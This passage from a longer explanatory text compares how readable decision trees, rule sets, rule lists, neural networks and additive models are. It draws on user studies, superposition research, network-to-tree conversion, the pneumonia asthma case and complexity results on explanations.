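Converting the tree to a set of rules makes predictions harder to look up, because the reader has to search for a rule that applies instead of following the answers to the right leaf. The trees in this experiment produced 66 rules on average, which is a long list to search by hand. Huang and Marques-Silva also mention the option of keeping the tree and writing the shortened explanation at each leaf. The reader can then follow the path to the prediction and read the explanation there.

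### Independent rules and else-if lists

A set of rules like this is closer to concurrent processing than a tree is, because no rule has to wait for another. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, train such rules as a two-layer neural network. Each unit in the first layer represents one rule, and the final unit checks whether any of them applies. A positive weight means that a feature must be present, a negative weight that it must be absent, and a zero weight that it doesn't matter. For the rule "no past default and no debt", a first-layer unit could compute

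1 − P − D

The result is 1 only if both features are absent, and the unit sets any other result to zero. If people find independent rules easier to understand than ordered ones, at least one concurrent format is easier to read than a sequential one.

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared two kinds of model in a study of 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a *decision set*, which is a collection of separate if-then rules, or a *decision list*, in which "else if" connects the rules and the first one that applies decides the case. Both models were trained on the same medical data.

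The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. They also wrote two descriptions of the patients the model would diagnose with a given disease. Two judges marked the descriptions, and the analysis left out those they disagreed on.

| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
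| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to conditions that the list leaves unstated. The loan rule shows what they mean. As a decision list, it would read:

1. If the applicant has a past default, refuse.
2. Else if the applicant has a stable income, approve.
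3. Else if the applicant has no debt, approve.
4. Else refuse.

The third line applies only to applicants who have no past default and no stable income, because the first two lines have already dealt with everyone else. Read alone, it seems to approve anyone without debt. Every line after the first has an unstated condition that none of the lines above it applied.

These negations become harder to work out when the earlier rules have several conditions. In one list in the paper, the first rule diagnoses lung cancer in smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, the second diagnoses depression in anyone at risk of it, and the third diagnoses diabetes in patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. To apply the diabetes rule correctly, a reader also has to check that the patient is not at risk of depression and either does not smoke or has no respiratory illness.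 When a rule with several conditions fails, the reader doesn't know which condition failed and has to keep several possibilities in mind.

The students' mistakes fit this account. With the list, they often forgot the negations or described one disease by the absence of another, for example by writing that patients without a lung cancer diagnosis probably had depression. With both formats, some described only one of several rules for a disease.

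However, the study does not isolate the effect of order. Different algorithms produced the two models, so their contents differed as well as their format. The list left out two rare blood cancers that the decision set covered. The average rule length was 3.17 conditions in the decision set and 8.46 in the list, but the figure for the list counts the conditions of all earlier rules again for every later one. It therefore measures how much a careful reader has to consider, not how long the rules looked on the screen. The marking also favoured the decision set, because a correct description of a list had to include the negations. The gap of 15 percentage points on the true-or-false questions is smaller but easier to interpret, because those questions had unambiguous answers.

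Independent rules can also have hidden conditions. If two rules in a decision set give different diagnoses for the same patient, the model needs a way to choose between them, and a default answer for patients whom no rule covers. Lakkaraju and colleagues' models used one of these fallbacks in 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset. The rules that Huang and Marques-Silva derive from a tree need neither fallback.

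### A larger tree against a rule list

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) found that 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning had less difficulty with a decision tree than with a rule list. Trees are also processed in sequence, which suggests that sequential processing itself did not cause the difficulty with lists. The tree and the list approximated the same, more complicated model of diabetes risk. The tree had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) and was much larger than the list.

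The students answered five questions about each model. In some, they had to give the prediction for a given patient, and in another they had to say which group of patients would benefit from a programme to stop smoking. Overall, they were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the list (p = 0.02). When asked which parts of the model were relevant to a particular group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. For the list, the correct answer was that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication.

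A tree and a rule list are both sequential, so order alone cannot explain this result. A more likely explanation is that a tree shows the context of each test. A reader can trace the branch from any test back to the root and see the earlier answers. In a list, the reader has to work out what the failure of each earlier rule implies. Bastani and colleagues point out that age appears in both the first and the sixth rule of their list, so anyone who wants to know how age affects risk also has to consider the four rules in between.

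This study has some of the same weaknesses as the Stanford one. The tree and the list were not two versions of the same rule, and Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the questions to each. They had also developed the method that produced the tree. In a separate test, using models that controlled a cart balancing a pole, they found no significant difference between a 15-node tree and a decision set. Together, the two studies suggest that readers struggle most with rule lists, but they give no clear reason to prefer either trees or independent rules over the other.

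### Mistaking the root for the most important feature

A tree also has to test one feature first, and readers may assume that feature is the most important. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) suggests that supposedly interpretable models have weaknesses as explanations, and this misreading is a plausible example.

The assumption that the feature tested first matters most happens to be right for the loan tree. Changing the answer about past default would reverse the decision for six of the eight possible applicants, compared with two for income and two for debt. The assumption is wrong for the rule about warning signs, because all the signs matter equally but a tree still has to test one first.

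Even the feature that matters most overall may be irrelevant to a particular prediction. The root test in the meningitis tree is whether the patient is over five. For a patient with petechiae, the answer makes no difference, because both branches lead to a positive diagnosis. Readers can easily overrate the root test because every path includes it. Removing redundant tests corrects this for individual predictions, but ranking the features requires a separate calculation.

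Features that are missing from a tree can mislead readers as well. *Masking* occurs when two features carry much the same information and the tree uses only one of them. If most borrowers with a salary also have savings, a question about savings may add little after one about salary. Savings might then never appear in the tree, even though they predict repayment almost as well as salary does. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) names masking as one of two important caveats about interpreting trees. The other is that small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree.

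### Trees that change with the data

This instability comes from the way an algorithm builds a tree. Suppose a bank has records of 100 borrowers, of whom 50 repaid. Of the 50 borrowers with a salary, 40 repaid, and of the 50 with savings, 39 did. Splitting on salary lowers the Gini impurity by 0.18 and splitting on savings by 0.157, so the algorithm makes salary the root.

The bank then finds errors in four records. Two borrowers who repaid had no salary, and two who did not repay did have one. Now only 38 of the 50 borrowers with a salary repaid. Splitting on salary now reduces impurity by only 0.135, so savings become the root. The algorithm chooses all later questions for the groups the root creates, so correcting 4% of the records could change every question in the tree.

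The two trees might still make similar predictions and would be equally easy to follow, but a reader would infer from one that the bank lends mainly on the basis of salary, and from the other that it lends mainly on the basis of savings. A reader who saw only one tree could not tell how close the choice had been.

Bastani and colleagues measured how much trees vary when the model they approximate stays the same. Their method generates artificial patients, uses the diabetes model to classify them and builds a tree from the classifications. They ran it ten times with different random samples and compared each pair of trees, counting how often nodes in the same position had the same feature and threshold. They did the same with an older method, born-again trees.

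| Sample size | Matching nodes, Bastani and colleagues | Matching nodes, born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 67% | 25% |

This is a strict measure, because swapping two questions near the top could make many nodes below them count as different even if the predictions hardly changed. Still, a third of the nodes did not match, even with the better method and the larger sample. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the sample grows, their trees become ever more likely to agree with a single ideal tree on almost every case. But they assume that one question is always best, with no exact ties. When two questions are nearly tied, as salary and savings are for the bank, choosing between them reliably may take a very large sample.

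Sampling more cases is therefore a partial remedy for instability, and it is possible only when the tree approximates an existing model that can classify any number of artificial cases. A bank that trains a tree directly on 100 past borrowers cannot generate more of them. It can shorten the tree's paths, but that will not show whether slightly different records would have produced a different tree.

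## Why is a neural network hard to follow when it processes its inputs all at once?

Sokol and Vogt do not explain why concurrent processing should make a neural network hard to follow. Even a network with only two units before the output shows part of the reason.

For a single unit j that receives the numbers x₁ to xₙ, the layer formula given earlier becomes

hⱼ = max(0, w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + wₙⱼxₙ + bⱼ)

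The function max(0, z) is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. Each unit has its own weights w and constant b, but every unit receives every input.

### A network with two units

Suppose a bank wants to flag loan applications with inconsistent paperwork. Let a be 1 if the application form lists a job, and let b be 1 if the applicant's tax record does. The bank flags the application if exactly one of the two is 1, a rule known as *exclusive or*. This network computes the rule:

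h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if b is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if b is 1. So a job listed on the application form has opposite effects depending on the tax record.

The reversal comes from the way the output combines the two units. When a rises, h₁ rises, and h₂ either rises or stays at zero, so neither unit reverses on its own. If b is 1, raising a adds 1 to both units, so the output changes by 1 − 2 = −1. Someone who studied only the first unit would correctly conclude that it counts the documents that list a job, but this would not help them predict whether one more such document will cause a flag or remove one.

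A decision tree for this rule also needs both features on every path. But it has one branch for a = 0 and another for a = 1, so a reader can see what b does on each branch. The network covers all four cases with the same formulas, so the reader has to separate the cases, which takes about a minute with two inputs.

### More inputs and more layers

A network with 100 input features, two layers of 100 units each and one output unit has 100 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 20,100 weights, and an ordinary calculation uses all of them for every prediction. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves uses ten tests per prediction. A unit in the network may return zero and so have no effect on later units, but the computer has to add up all 100 weighted inputs to calculate that zero. A reader who wants to know why the unit is inactive has to consider the same 100 inputs.

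The number of possible interactions also grows with the size of the network. In the small network, a has no effect on h₂ unless b is 1, because h₂ responds only when its total exceeds zero. Any of a unit's inputs can interact in this way, and 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Widening the layer adds units with different weights and cut-offs. With a second layer, a feature's effect depends on which units are active in each layer.

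In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue that deep networks are hard to interpret as a direct result of these dense connections, which combine many features in interactions that are hard to separate. It is a position paper without experiments. The count of pairs and triples is also only the number of interactions a network could have. Many weights in a trained network may be close to zero, and some researchers train networks to have few connections.

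### One concept across many units

Tracing interactions would be easier if each unit represented a single recognisable concept. Some do, but many do not. In a *distributed representation*, many units together represent each concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

For example, let s be 1 if an applicant is a student, and let e be 1 if the applicant is self-employed. Suppose two units without a cut-off at zero compute

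u₁ = s + e

u₂ = s − e

Together the two units keep all the information, but neither one stands for "student" or "self-employed". Half their sum is s, and half their difference is e. A unit in the next layer could recover either fact with suitable weights, and so could a person who knew which combination to use.

Geometrically, the two units' outputs in this example are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Being a student moves the point in the direction (1, 1), and being self-employed moves it in the direction (1, −1). The directions are at right angles, so a reader can measure movement along one without any effect from the other.

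*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that networks generally represent concepts as directions. Part of the evidence comes from networks that turn words into lists of numbers, where subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". If the hypothesis is right, the information in a distributed representation is orderly, but examining units one at a time is a poor way to find it.

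### Superposition

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. *Superposition* occurs when a network stores more concepts than it has units, so that some of the directions representing them must overlap. Elhage and colleagues set out to show that this happens, using networks small enough to understand completely.

Each of their networks had to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers and then recover the original list. Each number in the list, x, represented the strength of one concept. The network computed

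h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

where h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of the weight table W is the direction for one concept, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important concepts. The experimenters varied the *sparsity*, which is the probability that a concept is absent from an example. A concept that was present had a random strength between 0 and 1.

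The smallest case has two concepts and one unit, with W = [1, −1] and no constant. The compressed number is x₁ − x₂, which is positive for the first concept and negative for the second. The function max(0, z) then sets the output for the other concept to zero. The network recovers a concept perfectly when it appears alone, but loses both when they appear together at full strength, because they cancel out. At a sparsity of 90%, exactly one concept is present in 18% of examples and both are present in only 1%, so the network can represent a second concept with only rare errors.

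A person inspecting the unit has a harder time, because a value of 0.2 could mean that the first concept has a strength of 0.2 and the second is absent, or that the first is at 0.9 and the second at 0.7.

The best-known result in the paper comes from networks with five concepts of varying importance and only two dimensions in which to store them:

| Sparsity | Concepts stored | Arrangement of their directions |
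|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | At right angles |
| 80% | 4 | Two pairs of opposites |
| 90% | 5 | A pentagon |

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, a concept at full strength therefore adds cos 72°, or about 0.31, to the reading for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 to the reading for each of the other two. Elhage and colleagues call these false contributions *interference*. The function max(0, z) removes the negative contributions when no other concept is present, and a negative constant b reduces the positive ones. A network without this function cannot suppress interference this way, and in the experiments it stored only as many concepts as it had dimensions.

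Larger networks produced similar shapes. To measure how much of a dimension each concept occupied, the experimenters used

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the concept's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the network represents the concept, and the bottom measures how many concepts share its direction. For a pair of opposites, D is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In networks with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles and ⅖ for pentagons.

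The arrangement also depended on which concepts occurred together. Where possible, the networks stored concepts at right angles if they always occurred together and in opposite directions if they never did. Two concepts that rarely occur together can share a direction with little interference. This may explain why a single unit in a real network often responds to several things that people see as unrelated.

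Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" which of these results would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their setup. Seet and colleagues go further, calling superposition a central obstacle to assigning functions to parts of a network and an expected consequence of training densely connected networks. The toy experiments support a narrower conclusion, because superposition disappeared in them when concepts were common enough.

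*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the same toy network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components. The toy network is a useful test because its correct components are known. Each is one concept's column in W. If a concept is absent, researchers can *ablate* (remove) its column with little effect on the output. So although the same few units serve every concept, most columns are irrelevant to any one example. A person who knew the columns could ignore most of them, much as someone reading a decision tree ignores the branches a case does not take. Finding such components in a large network is harder because nobody knows in advance what they are.

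### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

Working in sequence is not enough to make a model readable. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to turn any neural network into a decision tree that makes the same predictions, but not every network becomes readable when converted this way.

The method relies on each ReLU unit having only two states. A unit is either off and returns zero, or on and returns its total unchanged. Once we know the state of every unit, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree therefore tests the state of one unit at a time, and each leaf contains a weighted sum.

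For the exclusive-or network, the first test is whether a + b is greater than 0, and the second is whether a + b − 1 is greater than 0:

| First unit | Second unit | Formula at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | a + b |
| On | On | (a + b) − 2(a + b − 1) = 2 − a − b |
| Off | On | None, because no input can lead here |

The weight of a is +1 at one leaf of this small tree and −1 at another, so the tree shows the reversal explicitly, which neither unit did.

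In a network with more layers, the tests for later units depend on the states of earlier ones. If we leave out the constants, the totals in the second layer are

W₂A₁W₁x

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, and A₁ is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Different states in the first layer give different tests in the second. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, proved that an exactly equivalent tree exists for every feedforward network with ReLU units. Aytekin extends the idea to units whose response is a smooth curve, but the tree for such a unit would need infinitely many branches.

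The tree has one level for each unit before the output, so a network with d such units needs up to 2ᵈ leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 units already gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Some of these branches are impossible, like the last one in the table above, and a computer can remove them without affecting any prediction.

Aytekin demonstrated the benefit with a network of four such units, trained to approximate y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves, and the cleaned tree had five. Each leaf contains the formula for a straight line, and the lines meet at x = −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. These boundaries are not symmetrical about zero, although the curve is, so the network has not learned the symmetry. Above 1, the network uses the line 3.47x − 2.83. For x = 4, which is outside the training range, this gives 11.05 instead of 16.

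A reader can learn all this from the tree because the network has only one input, so every test compares x with a threshold. With 100 inputs, each test compares a weighted sum of up to 100 features with a threshold. If the network also has 64 units, a path can contain 64 such tests and 6,400 weights, followed by another 100 weights at the leaf. Although the tests come one at a time, no one could keep even one of them in mind. Learning that a weighted sum of 100 features is greater than zero also doesn't rule out any of those features, so the reader has no fewer features to consider as they follow the path.

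Lee and Jaakkola (2019) showed in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that a network with M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves whose tests use weighted sums. This is possible because the tree's branches share parameters. Changing one weight in the network can therefore change tests and formulas throughout the tree, whereas editing a test in an ordinary tree affects only the cases that reach it.

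Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, describe a faster conversion program called RENTT. It builds only the branches that the training data reach, and can add others when a new case needs them. They timed it on networks trained on three small datasets, and compared it with an earlier program that also produces exact trees. For a network with 10,000 hidden units (those between the inputs and the output), they estimate that RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes, and the earlier program around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT would still need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory.

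Converting a network into a tree faster does not simplify the tree's tests. Villani and McBurney describe the equivalent trees as "white-box" models that allow people to fully understand a network's overall behaviour. But Monke and colleagues, who have built such trees, call them "possibly too complex to understand", and the number of weights on a path supports their view. Instead of having people read the tree, they use the formulas at its leaves to calculate each feature's contribution to a prediction. The resulting list of contributions is like that of an additive model, and it describes the network exactly for inputs that lead to the same leaf.

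### Which stored belief caused the answer?

Philosophers discussed a related difficulty long before networks reached their present size. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory worked like a neural network, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them would not exist.

Everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate states, each of which may or may not contribute to a particular conclusion or action. In one of the paper's examples, Inspector Clouseau hears that a butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would justify concluding that the butler is lying. People normally assume that there is a fact about which belief led Clouseau to this conclusion, or whether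 both did. This assumption is part of what Ramsey and colleagues call *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour.

They then trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights and constants in total. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not among the 16.

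No part of this network stores only the fact that dogs have fur. Each weight helps to encode many statements, and many weights contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored statement caused a particular output. A person who said that cats have legs might have been thinking of dogs, but the network has no separate record of dogs' legs that could have either contributed to the answer or not.

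A second network was trained on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added statement. In a decision tree, by contrast, a programmer can add an exception as a single test on one branch.

Critics replied that the network might store each statement separately in a way that is hard to notice. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory and still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out, and that finding a hidden code of this kind would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to the critics to show that such a code was likely.

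Other critics identified each belief with the pattern of activity it produces in the four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a belief lasts for years, whereas this pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement. The network's tendency to produce the pattern does last, but they argued that such tendencies are inseparable, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

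Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejected a different step, the inference that a belief causes nothing if no separate part of the network represents it. A state spread across many units can still be a cause. Egan compared beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease although its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also reported that Forster and Saidel had described a simple distributed network in which one could add or delete a single representation.

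Egan's reply is a good defence of beliefs but is less useful for interpreting a network. On this view, a particular piece of stored information can have caused an output, but the reply gives no way to find out which piece did. Egan acknowledged that it may not be obvious how to change one representation in a distributed network.

The work on superposition is more relevant to what Ramsey and colleagues conceded. If concepts correspond to directions, networks have a hidden code, although a direction for "dog" does not amount to a belief that dogs have fur. The weight components in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* come closer to what the philosophers were looking for, because they remain after the input is gone and matter for some inputs but not others. At least in the toy network, it makes sense to ask which components contributed to an output, even though they all share the same units.

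## Is the obstacle concurrency itself, or the interaction between parts?

A neural network differs from a decision tree in two ways. It uses all its inputs in the same step, and it lets each input change the effect of the others. To find out which of these makes networks hard to understand, we need a model that does the first without the second. Additive models come close, because they use every input at once but keep each input's contribution separate.

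### Additive models

The loan score is a very simple additive model, in which each feature has one weight. A *generalised additive model* replaces the weights with curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a risk p, this scale is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A reader can plot the curve for age to see how the score changes with age, without looking at any other curve.

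This simplicity has a cost. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, report that such models are significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. They suggest adding a small number of terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The learning algorithm fits the single curves first, then ranks the possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the best few. A reader can view each pair as a heat map.

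*Neural Additive Models* (2020) keeps the plain sum but makes each f a neural network with a single input. Such a model can have as many units as an ordinary network, and a computer can run its single-input networks in parallel, but no unit combines two features.

### A fault in a pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate rule-based system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than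 other patients. A hospital that used the rule-based system to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct this pattern, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

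Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project. It had 46 single-feature terms and terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The original researchers had not noticed these last two patterns.

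The repair is simple because every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting the asthma term does not shift the predictions as a whole. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the same edit and calls it conservative, since it gives patients with asthma an average risk when their true risk may be higher.

Caruana and colleagues also compared accuracy on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not:

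| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models did about as well as the best of the more complicated ones, although the table does not include a neural network. The case shows that people can find and remove a fault in a model that uses dozens of features at once, if they can read each contribution separately. It does not show that additive models are better than rules, because a rule-based system had exposed the asthma problem first.

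### Where a sum misleads

The pneumonia data also contain an interaction that a plain sum would miss. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. In a plain sum, the difference between an 80-year-old and a 30-year-old is f(80) − f(30) whether or not they have cancer, so it cannot be positive for one group and negative for the other. The age curve would be a compromise that described neither group well. For much the same reason, no sum with a cut-off can reproduce the exclusive-or rule for inconsistent paperwork.

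A term for age and cancer together solves the problem, but the contributions of single features are then no longer fully separate. A reader who wants to know the effect of age has to combine the age curve with the heat map.

Correlated features cause a different problem. One patient in the readmission data had been an inpatient 40 times in total, including 19 times in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. The contributions of these four counts to the model's prediction were 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21, which together multiply the odds of readmission by about three. A recent stay is included in all four counts, so a reader who looked only at the three-month curve would greatly underestimate how much recent stays matter.

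The data may not even determine how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Suppose that every borrower with a salary has savings and nobody else does. A score that gives one point for each makes the same predictions for these borrowers as one that gives three points for a salary and subtracts one for savings, but the second score makes savings look harmful. Real correlations are weaker, but models with different curves can still predict almost equally well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) includes a case in which a model with a curve specified by the experimenters was nearly as good as the best one. Additive models therefore share some of the instability of decision trees.

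Readers can also misread a single curve. People usually plot a neural additive model's curves by calculating their values at many points. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, used 1,000 evenly spaced points to find sets of features that seemed to guarantee a prediction even when the other features varied within a limited range. They then checked these sets with a verifier, a program that proves statements about neural networks. The verifier confirmed only 31% of the sets on one dataset and 25% on another, because a curve can dip sharply between two points.

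### How hard an explanation is to compute

Interpretability usually concerns people, but computer scientists have also studied how much calculation an explanation takes. Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, linear models with a single layer (such as the loan score) and multilayer networks on three main questions:

1. What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse this prediction?
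2. What is the smallest sufficient reason for it?
3. If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to "yes"?

They call the third question *counting completions*. They also ask how hard it is to check whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

In the table, "easy" means that a computer can answer in *polynomial time*, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are standard classes of harder problems, which have no polynomial-time method unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false. Problems complete for Σ₂ᵖ are believed to be harder than those complete for NP or coNP, and #P is the counting version of NP.

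| Question | Decision tree | Single-layer linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are harder than both trees and linear models on every question except counting, where they tie with linear models. Trees are easier than linear models on one question and harder on another. If using all the inputs at once were the obstacle, linear models should be harder than trees on every question.

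The loan score shows why linear models do well. An applicant with no past default, a stable income and no debt scores 1. A past default would lower the score by 2, and losing the stable income or taking on debt would lower it by 1. To find the smallest change that reverses the decision, the computer starts with the largest loss. A past default alone takes the score to −1, so one change is enough.

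To find the smallest sufficient reason, the computer holds the features with the largest losses fixed and lets the others vary. If it fixes only the lack of a default, the other two features can lower the total by 2 and reverse the decision. If it also fixes the stable income, debt can lower the total only to 0, which still leads to approval. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has two features. This method works because each feature's loss is the same whatever the other features do. Features can't be ranked this way in a tree, because a feature may matter on one branch and not on another.

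Counting is easier with trees because their leaves do not overlap. In the loan tree, one "approve" leaf covers two of the eight possible applicants and the other covers one, so the bank would approve three. In a linear model, 50 features with varied weights can produce about a million billion different totals, and the computer must count how many reach the cut-off. Counting is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, because many combinations then have the same total. Barceló and colleagues also showed that a computer can efficiently approximate the count for linear models, but not for multilayer networks.

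### Where the difficulty begins

The neural additive models of Bassan and colleagues allow a similar ranking. Their program finds the lowest point each curve can reach near the applicant's value, ranks the features by how far their curves could drop, and searches for the shortest sufficient list. For n features, the number of checks of the whole model grows with log n, whereas the search may require up to 2ⁿ checks for an ordinary network.

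On a breast cancer dataset, this method took 36 seconds and produced explanations averaging four features. A standard method that tries to remove features one at a time, in a fixed order, took 635 seconds and left almost 17. On one of the credit datasets, the new method was slower (318 seconds against 146), but its explanations had 5.6 features instead of 15.6.

Separate contributions do not make every question about a model easy to answer, because the parts also have to be simple. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that the difficulty depends on the inputs. If each feature has only a few possible values, the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason are easy to find for any additive model, because a computer can try every value on every curve. With continuous inputs, finding the smallest change is as hard for a neural additive model as for an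 ordinary network, because even a network with one input can have a lowest point that is hard to find.

A result in the same paper on *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the features, shows the effect of interaction particularly clearly. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when someone learns the feature's value, averaged over every order of learning the features. In a sum, learning a feature changes the expected output by the same amount in every order, so the calculation is easy when each feature has few possible values. Adding a cut-off to turn the sum into a decision makes the calculation #P-complete.

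The bank uses all three features at once to calculate both the loan score and the decision, but only the decision involves an interaction between them. If all eight applicants are equally common, a stable income has a Shapley value of +0.5 on the score for everyone who has one. Its value for the decision depends on the applicant's other features. For an applicant with no past default but some debt, it is 0.29, because the bank would reject that applicant without the income. For one with neither a default nor debt, it is 0.08.

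A similar change occurs between single units and networks. A single unit mixes all its inputs, yet it is easy to explain on three of the four questions in the table. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues note that finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for networks with one layer between the inputs and the output. The difficulty appears once units pass their results to other units, so mixing inputs within one step is not enough to cause it.

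More layers make interpretation harder, but the classes in the table are too coarse to show this, because the problems are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used *parameterised complexity*, which treats some aspects of a problem, such as the number of changes allowed, separately from its overall size. Under a standard kind of assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, they proved that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. This gives some support to Rudin's view that long chains of functions make networks opaque.

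These results all describe the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to explain than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues also considered only yes-or-no features and explanations of single predictions. More importantly, they did not test human readers, and they do not present computational difficulty as the right definition of interpretability. A computer can quickly find the smallest change to the input that would alter a linear model's prediction, even if the model has a million weights and no person could read it. A person can also follow a path through a decision tree without knowing the smallest sufficient reason for its prediction.

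The advantage of trees also depends on which inputs count. Suppose a tree classifies small images as the digit 0 or 1. A sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the remaining pixels, including settings that don't look like a digit. Excluding those settings requires a second model that recognises realistic images. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, proved that the difficulty of explaining the second model carries over to the first. In their example, finding a sufficient reason from which no pixel can be dropped goes from easy to NP-hard, even though the classifier is still a tree.

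### Many trees voting

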